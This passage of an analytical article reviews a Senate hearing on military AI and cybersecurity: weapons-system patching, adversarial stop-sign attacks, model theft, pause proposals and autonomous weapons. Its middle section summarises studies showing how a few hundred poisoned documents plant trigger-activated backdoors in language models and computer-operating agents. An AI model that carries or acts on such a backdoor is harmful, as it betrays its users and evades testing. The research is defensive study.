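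GAO's follow-up found a more basic problem: three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when DOD awarded them. The contracts were for a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Officials later added requirements to three contracts, but in two of them the new language only required the contractor to follow DOD policy. By contrast, one contract specified how much vibration the equipment had to withstand in transport, with separate figures for jet and propeller aircraft.

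AI cannot make up for a contract that does not require a secure system. DOD's own guidance warns programs about cybersecurity requirements: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." The five contracts dated from 2015 and 2016, before the services had issued much of their guidance, so later contracts may be better.

GAO's July 2026 assessment suggests that progress has since been slow and has partly reversed. Fewer major programs completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than the year before. Among programs on a faster track meant to produce results within five years, only 4 of 19 had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving to their next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Several programs planned to test later than DOD's guidance recommended. These figures measure when programs test, not how many flaws their systems have.

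More programs were applying zero-trust principles than in 2025, but most still had no zero-trust strategy. Some said they did not need one because their systems had no network connection. Lospinoso had told Congress that a similar assumption no longer holds. DOD wants its information technology organizations to adopt zero trust by 2027. In 2025 it issued guidance for the operational technology that supports weapons systems, but it had not yet written separate guidance for the weapons themselves.

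An old aircraft like the B-52 bomber can acquire new security problems when it gets new equipment. The Air Force is fitting a modern radar to all 76 B-52s and expects to fly them through the 2050s. According to GAO, the radar program and the program to replace the bomber's engines both plan to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production has started. DOD's guidance called for those tests during development, because flaws are harder to fix once time and money are running out. DOD still has a chance to find and fix weaknesses in the new equipment by ordinary means before installing it across the fleet.

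### When AI finds the flaws

At the hearing, Matheny warned that AI might automate the development of cyber weapons, or at least make it much faster, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. By 2026, AI was finding software flaws much faster than people could. This is a particular problem for weapons systems because many of them contain commercial and open-source software and share its flaws with civilian products.

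Weapons systems also take a long time to patch. Officials from one program told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. They had good reason to test carefully, since a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some systems in the field had to return to particular locations for updates. While a system waits for a patch, attackers can learn where the weakness is from the patch's public announcement. If a program updates its aircraft twice a year and AI doubles the rate at which researchers find flaws, the aircraft will carry about twice as many known flaws between updates.

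DOD and its contractors can use the same tools to search their own code, ideally before production starts. Lospinoso emphasized a different use of AI. Searching the code could help them remove weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but it would do little for a program that leaves 19 of 20 known flaws unfixed.

Faster discovery of flaws strengthens Lospinoso's case for monitoring. If a flaw is public and the patch will take months to test, DOD can ground the aircraft, cut some of its connections, or keep flying it and watch for an attack. In a war, DOD may have to keep flying it, and a detector on the data bus could then be the crew's only warning.

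## Attacks on AI models and the proposed pause

Software that monitors a data bus can also be attacked, for instance by slipping malicious messages into the traffic it learns from. Lospinoso did not give that example, but he raised the general problem when answering Manchin about the early internet. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he said that people built the internet to share information and thought about security afterwards, and that the country now spends hundreds of billions of dollars on the consequences. He warned the senators about adversarial attacks and data poisoning, and wanted developers to secure AI models before deploying them widely.

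### Stickers on a stop sign

An adversarial attack exploits a model that has finished training. Suppose a model *f* looks at an image *x* and should give the answer *y*. The attacker looks for a change *d* to the image that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximize L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε caps the size of the change. The cap prevents the attacker from swapping in a different picture. If it is small enough, a person still sees the original image while the model gives the wrong answer.

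Lospinoso's example was "sensational videos" in which a few dots on a stop sign make a self-driving car see a green light. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. An image classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph, and in 84.8 percent of the frames they checked from a video shot from a moving car. A second classifier labeled a stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 80" in 80 percent of the photographs and 87.5 percent of the frames. Both classifiers could only label images as types of traffic sign, so neither could have output "green light".

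The experiment didn't use a self-driving car either. The team filmed with a smartphone while driving at up to 20 mph, had full access to the classifiers, and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers produced the intended wrong answer about 70 percent of the time on one classifier and 60 percent on the other.

A car's software has to find a sign in a street scene before reading it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detection programs on pictures and videos from Eykholt and colleagues. Both programs detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack had since fooled one of the programs.

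*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later provided the best test on real cars, trying published methods for hiding signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 had no effect, although some attacks worked every time against certain functions. One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it.

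That memory makes a real sign hard to hide. Suppose a car gets 20 separate chances to detect a stop sign, and stickers on the sign defeat each one with 90 percent probability. To hide the sign, the stickers have to work all 20 times, and the chance of that is about 12 percent. But the same memory helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign. A fake that fools the car 10 percent of the time has about an 88 percent chance of working at least once in 20 tries. Similarly, if a drone remembered targets in this way, it would be harder to hide a tank from it but easier to fool it with a decoy.

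Lospinoso was therefore right that small physical changes can mislead a vision model, but he misdescribed the result, which made the attack sound more reliable against real cars than the later tests suggest.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens during training. An attacker who can alter some of the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model works normally when the trigger is absent.

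In an Associated Press interview soon after the hearing, *‘Adversarial AI’ a threat to military systems, Shift5′s Lospinoso says*, Frank Bajak asked Lospinoso whether data poisoning was happening. Lospinoso said it was not widespread, and gave the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so users bombarded it with abuse until it became abusive and Microsoft took it offline.

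Tay shows the danger of learning from strangers, but it is an imperfect example. According to press reports at the time, users got some of the worst messages just by telling Tay to repeat them, which does not require changing what a model has learned. Everyone could also see the problem within a day, whereas a military model with a backdoor might pass all its tests and fail only in a war.

Evidence since the hearing has made this kind of attack look more practical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They added documents to the training data that taught the models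 to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not.

Earlier research assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more text. For the largest model in this study, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for behavior more harmful than producing gibberish. It also thought that attackers' main difficulty was getting their documents into the training data, rather than producing enough of them.

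Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful attack. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used in the first stage of training models to operate a computer. The backdoor survived the later stages, which used only clean data. Its trigger could be as ordinary as a company's name in a file path. When the trigger appeared, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 percent. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal performance test would not have exposed them.

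The largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Planting 0.1 percent of the text would also be a lot for an attacker, since it came to about 100 million tokens, or pieces of words. The 250 documents contained about 420,000. The attack still worked some of the time at a rate of 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens.

Developers also can't count on clean data to dilute the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained existing models further on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and more clean data sometimes strengthened the effect. The attack still needed enough poisoned examples. When mixed with 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones taught one model to answer in German when the user was Michael, but 400 were too few.

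Results for text may not carry over to the images and sensor readings that many weapons systems use. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO poisoned models that recognize military vehicles by adding a distinctive patch to some of the training images. An enemy could later attach the same patch to a tank. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, and they questioned whether it would be practical. Their dataset was small, and they wanted larger ones before anyone drew firm conclusions.

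These studies partly support Lospinoso's view that data the military keeps to itself is an advantage. Far fewer people can tamper with the readings from an American aircraft than can post text on the internet. However, Liezenga and colleagues point out that military developers increasingly rely on public datasets and models trained by others, because building everything themselves takes too long. Those datasets or models could introduce a backdoor even if DOD's own data were clean. Lospinoso's plan to combine a whole fleet's data would also give an intruder one place to poison the data for every aircraft.

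### Theft, and attacking rivals' AI

Bajak began the interview by saying that Lospinoso's testimony had described two main threats to AI, theft and data poisoning. Lospinoso did not correct him, but the two threats he had named were data poisoning and adversarial attacks. His written statement does not discuss the theft of AI models, and at the hearing he came closest to the subject when he said that keeping models secret only buys time.

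Matheny wanted DOD's contracts with AI developers to include strong cybersecurity requirements to prevent theft of the developers' large models. Theft and poisoning need different defenses. A stolen model still works for the thief, so the owner has to protect the computers that store it. An attacker can poison a model without taking it from those computers, so the owner also has to check the training data and look for hidden behavior.

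Lospinoso and Matheny also wanted the United States to use these attacks itself. Lospinoso told Rounds that the country should invest in ways to "subvert adversary AI", and suggested that poisoning and adversarial attacks might degrade China's social scoring and intelligence apparatus. Matheny proposed federal research on breaking other countries' models. He listed the same two methods and model inversion, which means working out a model's training data from its behavior.

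Neither of them discussed how such an attack could go wrong. China's surveillance records are hard for outsiders to reach, just as American aircraft data is. Public text is much easier to poison, but American companies train their models on it too. Since 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, an operation against a Chinese language model could easily contaminate an American one.

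### The letter and the witnesses' replies

Rounds then asked about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, dated 22 March. Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* dates it to 12 April, possibly because the institute issued accompanying policy recommendations that day.

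The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They argued that developers were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. They feared a flood of propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and eventually the loss of control over civilization. They proposed that developers and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies did not stop quickly.

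Rounds thought the greater risk was that competitors would leap ahead. He asked the witnesses whether other countries would ever agree to a pause, and what would happen if the United States slowed down alone.

Matheny said that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible". He also doubted that democracies would know how to use the time. He preferred to delay China with the AI chip export controls the United States had introduced in October 2022, and to attract allies by leading on safety rules.

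Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from having given up an advantage. He also worried about whose values AI would reflect, since China had said generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not help anyone overthrow the state.

Lospinoso called the proposed pause "impracticable". He said adversaries would continue developing AI while the United States lost its influence over ethics and norms, fell behind in cybersecurity and military uses, and weakened its own industry. He also told Senator Schmitt that doing business in China was equivalent to providing technology to the Chinese military.

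The signatories had anticipated part of this, because they wanted a pause that was verifiable and included all the key actors. They did not explain how to achieve either, so Matheny's objection was serious. Lospinoso's warning about military uses was weaker. The letter expressly did not call for a general pause in AI development. A model that predicts when a hydraulic pump will fail, or detects an intruder on a data bus, can be far less powerful than GPT-4, so Shift5's work could have continued.

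Later, Schmitt asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Matheny feared that someone would use AI to develop cyber and biological weapons, most likely with a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. In his view, "the strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries could not steal their models.

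Matheny's argument weakens the case for racing ahead. If a Chinese competitor is a year behind but can steal each new American model within a month, the effective lead is one month, and faster progress in the United States helps both countries. No other witness replied to him. The transcript notes technical problems at that point, and Manchin then changed the subject.

### Security first, but no pause

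Lospinoso thus wanted the United States to secure AI before deploying it, and to develop it without stopping. The two positions are compatible if developers keep training new models but release them only after testing. Testing before release would help against adversarial attacks, which matter only once somebody relies on the model. It would help less against poisoning, because the damage occurs during training and tests may not reveal it. It would not help against theft, since a spy can steal an unreleased model.

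Holding back a release also requires a company willing to wait, and Lospinoso conceded that competition discourages the caution he had recommended to the senators. When Bajak asked why he opposed a pause but worried about the rush to sell AI products, he said that companies often rush a product to market and wish they had built in security only after it is hacked or does damage. He expected development to speed up and feared that "we might not pause enough" to do it securely and responsibly. He was talking about caution over individual products rather than a halt across the industry, so he had not quite changed his mind about a pause.

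Lospinoso told Schmitt that there was "a need for regulation, unfortunately", because technical controls could not reliably stop people from misusing AI. He did not propose any particular rule, but Matheny asked for a licensing system under which large models would have to meet security requirements before deployment. Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach.

### The proposals of 2026

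In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies revived the idea of slowing down in a different form. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to start working on the means of control before an emergency. This partly answers Matheny's objection that nobody could verify a pause.

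In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

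| | Future of Life Institute's letter, 2023 | Amodei's plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Use of a much stronger new model to build its successor |
| For how long | At least six months, once | Perhaps 60 to 90 days each time |
| Who enforces it | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | The US government, by law |

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported Amodei's call in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. His criticism has some merit, since a large company can more easily afford evaluators and assessments than a small one, but the waiting period would mostly restrict frontier companies, including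 Anthropic.

The witnesses' objection about China also applies here, because an American law would not make Chinese companies wait. A company that produced two much stronger models a year would wait four to six months in total, although it could continue its other research and sell the new models in the meantime. Whether the United States would lose its lead as a result depends partly on the problem of theft that Matheny raised.

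Some members of Congress want to go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Neither had become law by early December.

### Autonomous weapons

Rounds ended his questions about the pause by arguing that other countries were already using AI in combat. He said that in the Nagorno-Karabakh war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which began in September 2020, loitering munitions had picked their own targets "without a human ever ordering it". A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Lospinoso replied that this was "exactly accurate", and the other two witnesses agreed.

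The public evidence does not support such a definite answer. Azerbaijan used loitering munitions, including the Israeli-made Harop. The Harop can home in on radar signals by itself, but its manufacturer also describes a mode in which a person watches through its camera, chooses the target and can call off the attack. No public record shows that the munitions in this war selected targets without human involvement. Rounds had read classified reports on AI and may have known more, but he did not cite any evidence.

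Lospinoso wanted the United States to invest in research while developing norms for the use of such weapons, and he did not take the example as a reason to field them quickly. Later in the hearing he called for human oversight of AI because the models are brittle. He was firmer with Bajak, telling him that AI was not "ready for prime time" in a lethal weapon that makes its own decisions and adding, "we are just so far from that".

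DOD Directive 3000.09, which DOD reissued in January 2023, three months before the hearing, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before DOD fields them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

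The directive also requires DOD to test whether such a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts and tries to counter it. For a weapon that recognizes its targets by camera, the tests should include an enemy who puts a patch on a tank.
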